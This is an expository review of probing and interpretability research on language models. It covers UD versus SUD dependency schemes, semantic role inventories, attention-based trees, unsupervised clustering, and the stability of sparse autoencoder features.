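SUD's trees are taller than UD's in all 13 languages, though the difference varies widely. The table gives average heights for the nine languages whose preferences the paper discusses most.

| Language | Prepositions and postpositions (% of words) | Height in UD | Height in SUD | Increase | Scheme with the better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 25 | 4.40 | 8.18 | 3.78 | UD |
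| Hindi | 22 | 4.25 | 7.41 | 3.16 | UD |
| Chinese | 5 | 4.30 | 6.56 | 2.26 | UD |
| Hebrew | 14 | 5.07 | 7.30 | 2.23 | UD |
| Italian | 14 | 4.21 | 6.28 | 2.07 | UD |
| Finnish | 2 | 3.42 | 4.22 | 0.80 | SUD or neither |
| Basque | 2 | 3.49 | 4.18 | 0.69 | SUD |
| Turkish | 3 | 3.01 | 3.37 | 0.36 | Reported inconsistently |
| Korean | 2 | 3.86 | 4.07 | 0.21 | Neither |

Across all 13 languages, the increase in tree height from UD to SUD had a correlation of 0.82 with UD's lead over SUD. Height differences therefore account statistically for about two-thirds of the variation in the lead (0.82² ≈ 0.67). With so few languages, the correlation is uncertain, with a standard 95% interval of about 0.49 to 0.94. Height fits the Chinese result better than the share of prepositions does, because Chinese has few prepositions but much taller trees under SUD. Link length did not help explain the lead.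 UD's links are slightly longer on average (3.14 words against 3.00), yet UD scored higher, and differences in link length did not correlate significantly with differences in score.

One explanation is that the probe works better on shallow trees, whatever the model represents. The two losses make this plausible. The nine-word example has 36 pairs of words and only eight are linked, so most of the distance loss comes from pairs that the final tree does not use. In a taller tree those distances tend to be larger and more varied, and B must fit them too. The second matrix also has more levels to keep in order, five in the SUD example and three in the UD one. The errors partly fit this account, since the SUD probe was slightly better than the UD probe at finding roots and the words just below them but fell behind farther down.

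Tree height cannot fully explain the difference, though. SUD's accuracy fell faster than UD's as depth increased, whereas the two probes would do equally well on words at the same depth if SUD's only disadvantage were having more deep words. Basque is a more direct counterexample, because SUD fit better there even though its trees are on average 0.69 links taller than the UD trees. Kulmizev and colleagues suggest that auxiliaries, which make up 13% of the words in the Basque treebank and play a crucial role in the language, may be easier to decode in SUD.

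Another explanation is that BERT and ELMo connect content words to each other more directly than through function words. The results for nouns and prepositions support this. So does the timing of UD's lead, which appeared only after the first few layers, whereas a lead that came from the probe and the trees alone might be expected at every layer. However, early layers may contain little beyond information about nearby words, which would favor SUD's shorter links and could hide a bias toward shallow trees. Running both probes on an untrained network would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the controls did not include one.

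The correlation is consistent with both explanations, because the same function words that make SUD trees taller also break up direct links between content words. In the paper's treebank statistics, links that involve only nouns and verbs make up 31% of all links in Japanese under UD and 10% under SUD. In Korean, where the treebank merges many function words into the neighboring content words, the shares are 58% and 57%. Across the 13 languages, the fall in this share and the increase in height correlate at about 0.89. Either a model that favored links between content words or a probe that favored shallow trees would therefore produce a large lead for UD in Japanese and almost none in Korean. Some of the original correlation is also unavoidable, since two schemes that give nearly the same trees cannot get very different scores.

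It seems most likely that the probe and the model's activations both contribute to UD's lead. Kulmizev and colleagues write that lower tree height can largely explain the preference for UD. They add that SUD's structure is harder for the model to encode if the probe properly decodes the model's activations, but that condition is in doubt. An experiment could change how one type of function word is annotated at a time, for example by making prepositions heads but leaving auxiliaries as dependents. If UD's lead shrank or grew with tree height regardless of which words had changed, the probe would be the more likely cause. If prepositions and auxiliaries had different effects at the same height, the activations would probably be contributing.

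### Later work on the probe's weaknesses

A year later, Kulmizev and Nivre, two of the original researchers, took a more cautious view of the result. They asked whether a high UAS means that the annotated trees are the structures a model encodes, or whether other linguistically plausible trees could be decoded just as well. They attributed the preferences for UD or SUD to tree shape, the probe used, how the treebanks divide text into words, and the languages' use of word endings. They called the earlier study preliminary and a "cautionary tale", because the choice of scheme directly affects the conclusions about the model.

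The choice of method also affects which scheme fits better. *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax* (2022) built trees from attention patterns, the weights that set how much each token's vector draws on the others, and found that they fit SUD better.

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues tested which links the structural probe gets wrong. They trained it on English UD trees, using activations from BERT and two left-to-right models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They also tested a newer version, the polar probe, which also predicts each link's direction and type. Accuracy fell as linked words got farther apart in the sentence and as their heads got deeper in the tree. For heads at depth 10, the probes did about as well as an untrained method that measured distances between raw activations. Word predictability had little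 effect on accuracy.

These patterns could have come from the kinds of sentences in which long or deep links occur, so the team also wrote sentences that varied one property at a time. Adding adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", separates the subject from the verb without adding another noun. A distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. To vary depth, the team nested clauses, as in "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves". The innermost subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", stay side by side however many clauses surround them, but the probes linked them less often as the nesting increased.

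The probes also made errors on sentences with a single prepositional phrase. In "The mouse by the cat moves", for example, they often linked the verb to "cat" as well as "mouse", instead of linking "cat" to "by". This happened more often when the nouns were both singular or both plural, so that the verb agreed with either one. The errors were less common with BERT, which can use the words on both sides of a given word.

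Given these two weaknesses, SUD benefits from its shorter links but suffers from its taller trees. Height could still explain UD's lead, even though distance mattered more than depth in the nested sentences, because the schemes differ much more in height than in link length. On average across the 13 languages, SUD's trees are about 41% taller than UD's, while UD's links are only about 5% longer. Diego-Simón and colleagues trained only on UD, so their results do not show whether UD would keep its lead in Mistral or Llama.

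They offer several possible reasons for the errors. Most links in the training sentences join neighboring words, which could bias the probe toward short links. The models might encode syntax in a nonlinear form that a matrix distorts, or they might not represent the difficult structures accurately. Only the last would be a fact about the model's grammar, and the probe's score looks the same in all three cases. Newer tests do not suggest that the problem has gone away. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026), which is about syntax that UD cannot express, reports that structural probes on 13 models recovered 56% to 67% of UD's links in English.

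An average like this can hide large differences between types of link. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) scored each type separately in five models, the largest with 6 billion parameters. They used the same mixed scheme as Hewitt and Manning. Links between a passive auxiliary and its verb were among the easiest to recover. Links from a verb to an adverbial clause, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them", were among the hardest, although the two types are about equally common. Links from a preposition to its noun, which SUD has and UD reverses, behaved almost exactly like links from a verb to its direct object.

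Most of the variation between types was predicted by how far apart the linked words tend to be and how varied the heads are, measured by the similarity of their word vectors. Vigneaux and colleagues conjecture that models find the head of a given dependent, which is harder when the possible heads are very different.

That second factor depends partly on the annotation scheme. UD and SUD both link "from" to "room", but the head is the noun in UD and the preposition in SUD. English has thousands of nouns but few prepositions, so switching from UD to SUD would make the heads much less varied without changing which two words the probe has to connect.

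## The same phrases under three inventories of semantic roles

UD and SUD differ in which words they link. Schemes for semantic roles, which record who did what to whom, can label the same words differently. In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) trained probes on three such schemes, using the same English sentences and the same multilingual BERT activations. The probes were about equally accurate, but they drew on different layers of the model.

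### Three ways to label a gift

In "John gave Mary a book", John is the giver, Mary is the receiver and the book is the thing given. "Mary was given a book by John" has a different grammatical subject, but each participant plays the same part in the event. That part is the participant's semantic role. Linguists disagree about how many roles to distinguish and whether different verbs should share them, so several inventories exist. Here are two sentences under three of them:

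| Sentence | Participant | PropBank | VerbNet | FrameNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John gave Mary a book | John | Arg0 | Agent | Donor |
| | Mary | Arg2 | Recipient | Recipient |
| | a book | Arg1 | Theme | Theme |
| Mary bought a car | Mary | Arg0 | Agent | Buyer |
| | a car | Arg1 | Theme | Goods |

PropBank numbers its roles. Arg0 is the participant most like a doer, Arg1 is the one most like a thing acted on, and the meaning of the higher numbers depends on the verb. VerbNet uses one set of about 30 named roles for all verbs and sorts verbs into classes by their grammatical behavior. FrameNet groups words by the kind of situation they describe, called a frame, and each frame has its own roles.

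The information a probe needs therefore depends on the inventory. John and the Mary who buys the car are both subjects of active verbs, which is usually enough to predict Arg0 or Agent. To choose between Donor and Buyer, a probe also needs information about the verb.

The English data came from the PropBank corpus, with VerbNet and FrameNet labels added through SemLink, a project that maps the inventories onto each other. Kuznetsov and Gurevych used 11,300 sentences with 23,900 labeled participants. These participants fell under 5 different labels in PropBank, 23 in VerbNet and 189 in FrameNet.

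### Edge probing and layer weights

*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing, the method behind this comparison. The researcher selects two phrases in a sentence, such as "eat" and "strawberry ice cream", gives the probe their activations, and trains it to predict how the phrases are related. The probe receives nothing else from the sentence, so any information it uses about the rest must already be in those activations.

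Kuznetsov and Gurevych simplified the probe to a linear one that reads one token from the verb and one from the participant. Each role r has its own weights, and its score is a sum:

score(r) = uᵣ·h(verb) + vᵣ·h(participant) + bᵣ

They didn't choose a layer in advance. Instead, each h is a weighted combination of the word's activations at every layer:

h = γ Σ s(ℓ) h(ℓ)

The layer weights s(ℓ) are positive and add up to 1, and γ is an overall scale. Training adjusts them together with the rest of the probe, so a large weight means that layer was useful to the probe. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) summarizes such weights by their mean layer, Σ ℓ·s(ℓ). Kuznetsov and Gurevych learned one set of weights for the verb and another for the participant.

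A mean can hide a lot. A probe that relies only on layer 6 has the same mean as one that splits its weight evenly between layers 4 and 8. Kuznetsov and Gurevych therefore also compared whole sets of weights. They trained probes on simpler tasks, which they call anchor tasks, such as identifying a word or naming the grammatical relation between two words. They then measured how far the role probe's weights, P, were from each anchor's weights, Q, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

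D(P‖Q) = Σ P(ℓ) log(P(ℓ)/Q(ℓ))

The divergence is 0 when the weights are identical. Suppose a model has two layers and a role probe gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Its divergence is about 0.03 from an anchor with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and about 0.53 from one with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The role probe therefore weights the layers much more like the first anchor does.

### Similar accuracy, different layers

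In English, the probes reached accuracies of 0.96 for PropBank, 0.94 for VerbNet and 0.92 for FrameNet. These are the best scores from 20 passes through the training data, so they slightly overstate the probes' accuracy. On an untrained copy of the model, the scores were 0.67, 0.47 and 0.18. PropBank has the highest accuracy and FrameNet gains the most from the model's training, but under each inventory the probes made 88% to 90% fewer errors on the trained model than on the untrained copy. These results give little reason to call any one inventory the model's own.

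The mean layers do differ:

| What the probe predicts, and from which word | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Word form | 4.80 | 5.20 |
| Dictionary form and part of speech | 4.99 | 5.09 |
| Grammatical relation, from the head | 5.36 | 6.01 |
| PropBank role, from the verb | 5.47 | 5.18 |
| VerbNet role, from the verb | 4.28 | 5.24 |
| FrameNet role, from the verb | 4.36 | 5.13 |
| PropBank role, from the participant | 6.11 | 6.12 |
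| VerbNet role, from the participant | 6.05 | 6.06 |
| FrameNet role, from the participant | 6.16 | 5.75 |

The three English probes used nearly the same layers for the participant. For the verb, the PropBank probe's weights resembled those of the probe for grammatical relations, while the VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied on lower layers, much like the probes for word identity. The comparison with the anchor tasks showed the same split.

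The scoring formula may explain this. If the verb is "gave", its activation can raise the scores of Donor, Recipient and Theme, and the participant's activation can then determine which of the three scores highest. The verb's identity is less useful to a PropBank probe, because Arg0 and Arg1 occur with nearly all verbs. The layer weights would then depend on what information about the verb the labels require.

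Kuznetsov and Gurevych also infer that BERT's lower layers implicitly encode the verb's sense. They note that the VerbNet probe gave some weight to deeper layers associated with syntax, which fits VerbNet's grammatical verb classes. Their evidence for word sense is weaker than their evidence for word identity, because a probe can get from "bought" to the buying frame by recognizing the word, without telling senses apart. A better test would use only verbs that belong to several frames, such as "call", which can mean to phone or to name.

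### Where the German labels came from

German PropBank did not follow this pattern. Its verb weights had a mean layer of 5.18, close to the means for VerbNet and FrameNet and well below the 6.01 for the grammatical relations probe.

Kuznetsov and Gurevych trace this to how the German labels were made. Annotators originally labeled the German sentences with FrameNet-style frames. For a 2009 parsing competition, researchers converted those labels semi-automatically into PropBank's numbered labels. The resulting labels look like PropBank's, but there are 10 of them, compared with 5 in the English data, and they are used consistently within each frame.

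Kuznetsov's dissertation, *The Role of Linguistics in Probing Task Design* (2021), gives an example from German. The verbs for "welcome", "criticize" and "regret" all belonged to one frame, about expressing a judgment. The conversion turned that frame's role for the thing being judged into Arg3, so the direct objects of all three verbs are labeled Arg3. The direct object of the verb for "defend", which belonged to another frame, is labeled Arg1. To label a direct object correctly, a probe needs to know which group the verb belongs to, just as it would with FrameNet's own labels.

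Neither study tested this explanation, for instance by relabeling the German sentences in the English style. The cause could instead be German itself, although the other probes used the layers in broadly similar ways in both languages. It could also be the size of the German dataset, which has only 2,800 sentences. Kuznetsov found that training on fewer English sentences spreads the weights more evenly across layers, which would make any two probes look more alike. But the broad English pattern was already visible with 500 to 1,000 sentences, so size is unlikely to be the whole reason.

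The history of the labels therefore remains the best explanation. Someone who knew only that both datasets used PropBank could easily have concluded that BERT handles German verbs differently from English ones.

### What it means to locate a concept in a layer

Tenney, Das and Pavlick used layer weights to argue that BERT repeats the steps of a traditional language-processing system: parts of speech, then syntax, then semantic roles, then links between words that refer to the same thing. They used PropBank's semantic roles. With VerbNet or FrameNet labels, the English verb weights fall below the syntax probe's, while the participant weights stay above them. The claim that semantic roles come after syntax therefore applies only to PropBank's roles, or only to the participant word, which is one of the two words the probe reads.

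The answer also depends on the measure. Tenney and colleagues also gave the probe one more layer at a time and recorded how much its score improved. In the 24-layer version of BERT, most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, but the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. They suggest that shortcuts solve many examples early, while harder ones need later layers. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) adds that the weights come only from the training data, so they don't show which layers matter for new examples.

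Even the format of a task can affect which layers seem to handle it. Kuznetsov and Gurevych found that a probe for whether one sentence follows from another relied on late layers, as one might expect of a task about meaning. Kuznetsov later trained a probe only to predict which of two sentences was longer, and it relied on layers 8 to 10. He concluded that at least some of the original effect came from presenting sentences in pairs.

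In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the evidence for the layer-by-layer order and found that it "lacks conclusive empirical support". *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) still describes syntax before semantics as the emerging consensus and partially confirms it with other methods. A rough order may well hold in many models, but a statement that a model represents semantic roles at layer 6 needs to specify the labels, the word, the measure and the task format.

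### Repeated examples in the test sets

A probe can also label test items correctly by memorizing training examples, as it can with Hewitt and Liang's random tags. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, checked 17 edge-probing datasets for test items that also appear in the training data, always with the same label. Such items made up 98% of one part-of-speech test set and 32% of the semantic-role test set, which uses PropBank labels.

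They then removed these items and tested linear probes on the rest. For parts of speech, their figures imply that accuracy fell from about 97% to 82% with BERT and from about 62% to 17% with an untrained copy. Memorization had greatly inflated the untrained network's accuracy, and it may also have helped the untrained network in Voita and Titov's experiment.

The filter mattered less for semantic roles. BERT's score fell from about 73% to 68% and the untrained copy's from about 51% to 44%, so the gap between them hardly changed. Training had clearly given BERT's activations information about roles that memorized phrases could not supply. The same was not true when linear probes had to judge whether two words in the Penn Treebank were grammatically linked. On the filtered test for that task, BERT scored 64.5% and the untrained copy 63.1%.

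Kuznetsov and Gurevych didn't report this kind of overlap, and it could differ between their inventories even though the text is the same. Suppose "John" and "called" occur together twice in the training data, once about a phone call and once about naming a boat. John is Arg0 both times in PropBank, so a probe can memorize the role for that pair of words. In FrameNet he may have two different roles, so memorizing one role for the pair would not be enough.

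### What identical text does not control

Using the same sentences keeps the text and the activations fixed but leaves several differences between the labels.

The most obvious difference between the inventories is the number of roles. In the English data, PropBank has an average of 4,780 examples per label, VerbNet has 1,039 and FrameNet has 126. FrameNet's probe is also much larger. Each activation has 768 numbers, and the probe needs twice that many weights for each role, so it has 7,680 weights for PropBank's 5 roles and 290,304 for FrameNet's 189. Rare labels are harder to learn and to guess than common ones, so FrameNet's slightly lower accuracy may not reflect anything about the model.

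In PropBank, the meaning of a numbered role depends on the sense of the verb, which the probe neither receives nor predicts. A correct Arg2 prediction therefore doesn't show that the activations distinguish a receiver from whatever Arg2 means for another verb. FrameNet's labels include that distinction, so predicting them requires information about the verb as well as the role.

SemLink makes the inventories more alike than they would be in independently annotated text. Kuznetsov and Gurevych kept only verbs whose roles all had clear counterparts in VerbNet and FrameNet, which removed many of the cases where the inventories might conflict. In the remaining data, the FrameNet label is largely the PropBank label translated according to the verb's frame. This could explain the whole English result, in which the verb weights changed but the participant weights hardly did.

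An artificial inventory could test this. A researcher could pick half of the verbs at random and rename their Arg1 labels as Arg6, a label PropBank doesn't use. The new distinction would have no linguistic meaning, but a probe would need to recognize the verb to predict it. If the verb weights then moved to the layers used for word identity, the shift in the original experiment would not be evidence that BERT has anything like FrameNet's frames.

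A study can also do without an inventory. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) uses plain questions such as "Who took a walk?" instead of role names. Kuznetsov and Gurevych tried ratings of eleven properties, such as whether a participant acted on purpose. Their linear probes accounted for 83% of the variation in whether the participant was sentient and 75% for acting on purpose, but only 22% for being created and 11% for being destroyed. Probes on the untrained model accounted for 11% or less of each. The best-predicted properties mostly describe doers, who tend to be grammatical subjects, and several of these probes used the participant's layers much as the syntax probe did. A probe for sentience may therefore rely partly on which participant is the subject.

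## Structure extracted without training on labels

Several other methods extract links, groups or directions from a model first and use people's labels mainly to score the result.

### Trees from attention

Each layer of BERT has several attention heads (12 in the smaller version), and each head has its own weights for how much one word's vector draws on another's. If grammatically related words get high weights, a researcher can build a tree by linking the pairs with the highest weights. But two words can also get a high weight because they have similar meanings.

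Jian and Reddy's method, from *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax*, is meant to filter out these other links. Replacing "kids" with "girls" in "the kids run in a park" leaves the grammar unchanged, so a weight that reflects grammar should stay about the same, but one that depends on the meaning of "kids" may change.

The method handles one word at a time. For "thought" in "just thought you'd like to know", BERT proposes replacements such as "figured" and "knew", and a tagger keeps those with the same part of speech. BERT then processes the new sentences. In each one, the method averages the weights from all the attention heads in a layer, which gives a single weight a(i, j) from word i to word j. It then averages again across sentences:

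A(i, j) = average of a(i, j) over the sentences in which only word i varies

Doing this across the sentence gives a weight for every pair of words. The final tree is the one that links all the words with the largest total weight.

Nothing in this procedure trains on trees. Labels do come in at two points, since the tagger uses UD's parts of speech and Jian and Reddy chose layer 10 with the help of annotated sentences. They then scored the trees for 1,000 English sentences against both schemes, by the percentage of annotated links recovered regardless of direction (UUAS):

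| Attention weights from | UD | SUD |
|---|---|---|
| The original sentence only | 44.3 | 56.0 |
| Ten substitutions per word | 46.4 | 59.0 |

The attention method clearly favors SUD, whereas the structural probe favored UD. SUD was already 11.7 points ahead without the substitutions, so they don't explain its lead. Jian and Reddy suggest that the two methods may recover different kinds of information. The methods also have different biases, and the structural probe may favor UD's shallower trees because it has to fit distances. The attention method doesn't have to fit distances, but it could favor SUD if attention is strongest between neighboring words.

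### How much do neighboring words explain?

The attention trees recovered 76.1% of UD's links between neighboring words and 24.9% of its longer links. Together with the overall score of 46.4, these figures imply that about 42% of UD's links join neighbors, compared with about 57% of the attention trees' links. Linking every word to the next one would therefore score about 42, only four points below the attention method.

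Linking neighbors probably does better on SUD. In "the dog has chased the cat from the room", it gets four of UD's eight links right and five of SUD's, if we attach "dog" to "has" as real SUD does. But this advantage would have to be very large to explain SUD's whole lead. If the attention trees recovered SUD's short and long links at the same rates as UD's, a score of 59 would require about two-thirds of SUD's links to join neighbors:

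24.9 + 0.67 × (76.1 − 24.9) ≈ 59

Jian and Reddy don't report the actual share. It was 48.9% in Hewitt and Manning's news text, whose labels also treat prepositions as heads. If SUD's share is about 50%, neighboring words account for roughly a third of its lead.

The trees also contain some long links that a preference for linking neighboring words cannot explain. In sentences such as "The pilot that the minister likes cooks", they linked the last verb to "pilot" or its article 79.5% of the time, whereas linking neighbors would join "cooks" to "likes".

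Prepositions probably explain much of the remaining lead. UD links a verb to the noun in a prepositional phrase, such as "chased" to "room", while SUD links the verb to the preposition, "from". A tree can't contain loops, so if it links "from" to "room", it can link "chased" to at most one of them. The attention trees recovered 59.9% of the links between a noun and its preposition or similar marker, which UD and SUD share, but only 2.3% of UD's links between a verb and the noun in a prepositional phrase.

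This doesn't necessarily mean that BERT treats the preposition as the more important word. By layer 10, the vector for "from" may already contain information about "room", so "chased" could get that information by attending to "from". The attention weights show where a word's vector draws from, but not what information it ends up containing.

The result also depends on averaging all the attention heads in the layer. When Jian and Reddy instead used UD labels to choose the heads for each grammatical relation, the UD score rose to 62.0, higher than SUD's score with averaging. They didn't try choosing heads with SUD labels, so the study doesn't show which scheme would score higher if heads were chosen for both.

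### Attention heads that split and merge relations

The selection method comes from Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*. The method uses annotated sentences to pick up to four attention heads for each relation and direction, at most 96 choices in total, while a structural probe has thousands of adjustable weights. It also needs little annotation. Directed trees for English scored 43.6 UAS with 20 annotated sentences and 52.0 with 1,000.

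The attention heads didn't match UD's relations one to one. One head in layer 3 linked adjectives to their nouns when the two were at most two positions apart, and another in layer 7 did so when they were farther apart. UD has a single relation for both cases. Conversely, some heads in multilingual BERT covered several UD relations, linking adjectives, auxiliaries and determiners to the words they belong to, in every language tested except Japanese.

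Limisiewicz and colleagues also changed UD's annotation in three places where BERT's attention systematically differed from it. They made copulas the root of the sentence, treated "there" in "there is a spoon" as a subject, and attached each item in a list to the previous item instead of the first. The changes for copulas and lists resemble SUD, but the team kept its own version because attention also differed systematically from SUD. Accuracy at finding a verb's subject was 76.0% with the modified labels and 70.1% with standard UD. Some improvement was to be expected, since they chose the changes after looking at the attention patterns. Still, comparing only UD and SUD would not have shown that a mixture of the two, with some additions, fit better than UD.

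In Korean and Turkish, the method's trees scored lower than trees made by simply linking each word to its neighbor on one side. Limisiewicz and colleagues suspect that multilingual BERT was trained on too little text in languages with their word order.

### Categories from a yes-or-no task

The same approach can be applied to categories of phrases. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, trained a probe to judge whether a phrase was a named entity, such as a person, place or date, without telling it which kind. Their method, latent subclass learning, gives the probe 32 unnamed classes. Each class i has its own weights wᵢ, and the probe combines the 32 scores into one probability:

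P(entity | x) = σ(log Σ exp(wᵢ·x))

Here x is a vector computed from the phrase's activations, and σ is the function that turns a score into a probability in ordinary logistic regression. Suppose there are two classes and a phrase scores 2 for the first and −1 for the second. The combined score is log(e² + e⁻¹) ≈ 2.05, which gives a probability of about 0.89, and the phrase is assigned to the first class. The label constrains only the combined probability. A high score in any class is enough, so the probe can use different classes for people and dates if their activations differ.

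It can also put everything in one class. The training loss discourages this with one term that favors using all the classes equally often and another that favors assigning each phrase clearly to one class. With BERT, these terms raised the effective number of entity classes from 2.85 to 7.0 and lowered accuracy on the yes-or-no task from 96% to 88%. Michael and colleagues used agreement with human labels to help choose the terms' strength, so the number of classes is partly the researchers' choice.

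With ELMo, the probe grouped people separately from other entities, with an agreement score of 0.81 out of 1 against the human labels. With BERT, it tended to group people with countries and nationalities and scored only 0.48 for them, but it scored higher on dates (0.70, against 0.38 with ELMo). The human labels separate cardinal numbers ("three") from ordinal ones ("third"). With both models, the probe instead grouped small numbers, up to about seven, with the ordinals and apart from larger numbers.

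For semantic roles, the effective number of classes was about 19 with BERT and 22 with ELMo, compared with 8.7 for the PropBank labels. The probe split Arg0 and Arg1 especially finely, as one would expect if the activations reflect the particular verb, since a PropBank role covers different things for different verbs. Some of the broader groupings may just reflect word order, because Arg0 usually comes before the verb and Arg1 after it.

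Michael and colleagues describe the test as having high specificity but low power. When the probe finds a category of people without labels for people, that is good evidence that the distinction is prominent in ELMo's activations. Its failure to find this category with BERT is much weaker evidence against one. A probe trained on BERT's activations with the full set of entity labels agreed closely with those labels (0.87 overall), so the activations contained most of the information. BERT also splits rare words into pieces, which may make names harder to recognize as a group.

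### What a matching cluster means

Clustering doesn't need even a yes-or-no label. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) took BERT's final-layer activations for about 210,000 words of news text and repeatedly merged nearby groups until 1,000 clusters remained. They counted a cluster as matching a part of speech if at least 90% of its words had the same tag, and 30% of the clusters did. They also found that 23% matched a pattern of capitalization, though a cluster can count toward both figures.

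When Dalvi and colleagues merged the tags into nine broad ones, the share of clusters matching a part of speech rose to 50%. They conclude that BERT has learned coarser parts of speech than the original tags. But merging tags can never lower the number of matches, because every cluster that matched before still matches. It can also add matches. A cluster of 60% singular and 40% plural nouns didn't match before, but does once both count as nouns. Merging the tags into nine random groups would show how much of the increase comes from having fewer tags.

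A matching cluster may also be much narrower than its tag. There are 297 matching clusters and only 45 Penn Treebank tags, so many clusters must share a tag. For example, BERT's activations separated decimal numbers used in percentages from those used for amounts of money, but both clusters match the same tag, the one for cardinal numbers.

Three annotators examined 279 of the clusters. They judged 87% meaningful and described them with 174 different labels, 152 of them semantic. A researcher with a list of grammatical tags would not have looked for one of the clusters, which grouped "housekeeper", "maid" and "nanny" with "mothers" and "aunt", even in sentences that gave no sign of the person's gender.

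The results also depend on the researchers' choices. They set the number of clusters by hand after two automatic methods gave unreliable results. They also left out closed-class words, which belong to small, fixed classes such as prepositions, to save memory. The clusters therefore can't help decide between UD and SUD, which differ mainly in how they treat these words.

In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) applied the method to all layers of seven models and compared the clusters with a wide range of human-defined concepts. Depending on the model, 44% to 72% of clusters matched at least one concept. Two multilingual models had the highest shares, but many of their clusters were just words containing the same string of letters. A high overall match can therefore reflect how a model splits up words more than it reflects grammar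 or meaning.

### Sparse autoencoders and feature splitting

A cluster puts each word in a single group, but "Einstein" is a name, a scientist and a German all at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead describes each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. In one common version, the SAE takes an activation h and computes

z = TopK(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

where TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the others to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and z records how strongly each feature is active. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make ĥ as close to h as possible. Researchers then work out what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it.

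These features often split when the dictionary is larger, whereas one would hope to find the same ones if they were the model's own basic concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, recall an earlier SAE with a single feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text. A larger SAE had separate features for letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes ordinary text.

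Larger dictionaries can also combine concepts. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six features can have one for each color and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two features. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training favors fewer active features, so the larger dictionary can learn a "blue square" feature even though the model represents "blue" and "square" separately.

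To find out whether larger SAEs add anything new, Leask and colleagues inserted features from an SAE with 1,536 features into one with 768, both trained on GPT-2. They compared feature directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Of the 1,536 features, 657 had a similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller SAE, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding features like these tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE was missing information as well as dividing up concepts more coarsely.

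They then trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a much larger one, which had 49,152 features. It broke the feature for Einstein down into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the feature directions. The second SAE's training also favors short descriptions, as the first one's did, so there is no more reason to consider its features basic.

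Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features. But feature splitting doesn't show that the model lacks broader categories. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), this kind of method cannot avoid splitting hierarchies, so it would split "base64" even if the model represented both the broad category and its parts.

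Splitting may have limits in simple cases. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested SAEs on small networks trained on tasks with a known limit on the number of meaningful features. As the dictionary grew, the number of features leveled off if the penalty on active features was strong enough, but kept rising if the penalty was weak. Nobody knows the right number for a language model in advance, so it is hard to tell whether the penalty is strong enough.

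### Do the same features come back?

Even with the dictionary size fixed, an SAE's features depend partly on the random seed used in training. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their seed. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a feature with a similarity to it of 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

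In a separate comparison of dictionary sizes, the share of stable features changed in different ways depending on the model and layer:

| Model and layer | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 45% | 44% | 43% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42% | 56% | 63% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51% | 57% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 68% | 63% | 51% |

Removing the stable features harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Automatically written descriptions mentioned pieces of words for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, and they mentioned phrases more often for stable features.

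An unstable feature can still reflect something real. Two SAEs can use different directions to describe the same part of the activation space, just as a position on a map can be described using north and east or northeast and northwest. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features spanned a similar space from run to run, even though the individual features differed. They also built artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 reliably, but the features they found in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

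Checking for stability helps rule out features that don't reflect anything the model learned. Most of the stable features disappeared when the experiment was repeated on an untrained GPT-2. Automatic descriptions of the untrained model's features could still score highly, so an understandable description alone is weak evidence that a feature was learned.

But stability depends on the SAE's settings and design as well as the model. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on a small model and changed only how many features could be active at once. About 64% of features were stable across three runs when the limit was 64 active features, 56% when it was 128, and only 3% when it was 256. Most features at the 256 limit were rarely active, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable. In Gerasimov and colleagues'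 experiments, 81% of features were stable in an older SAE design, though it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

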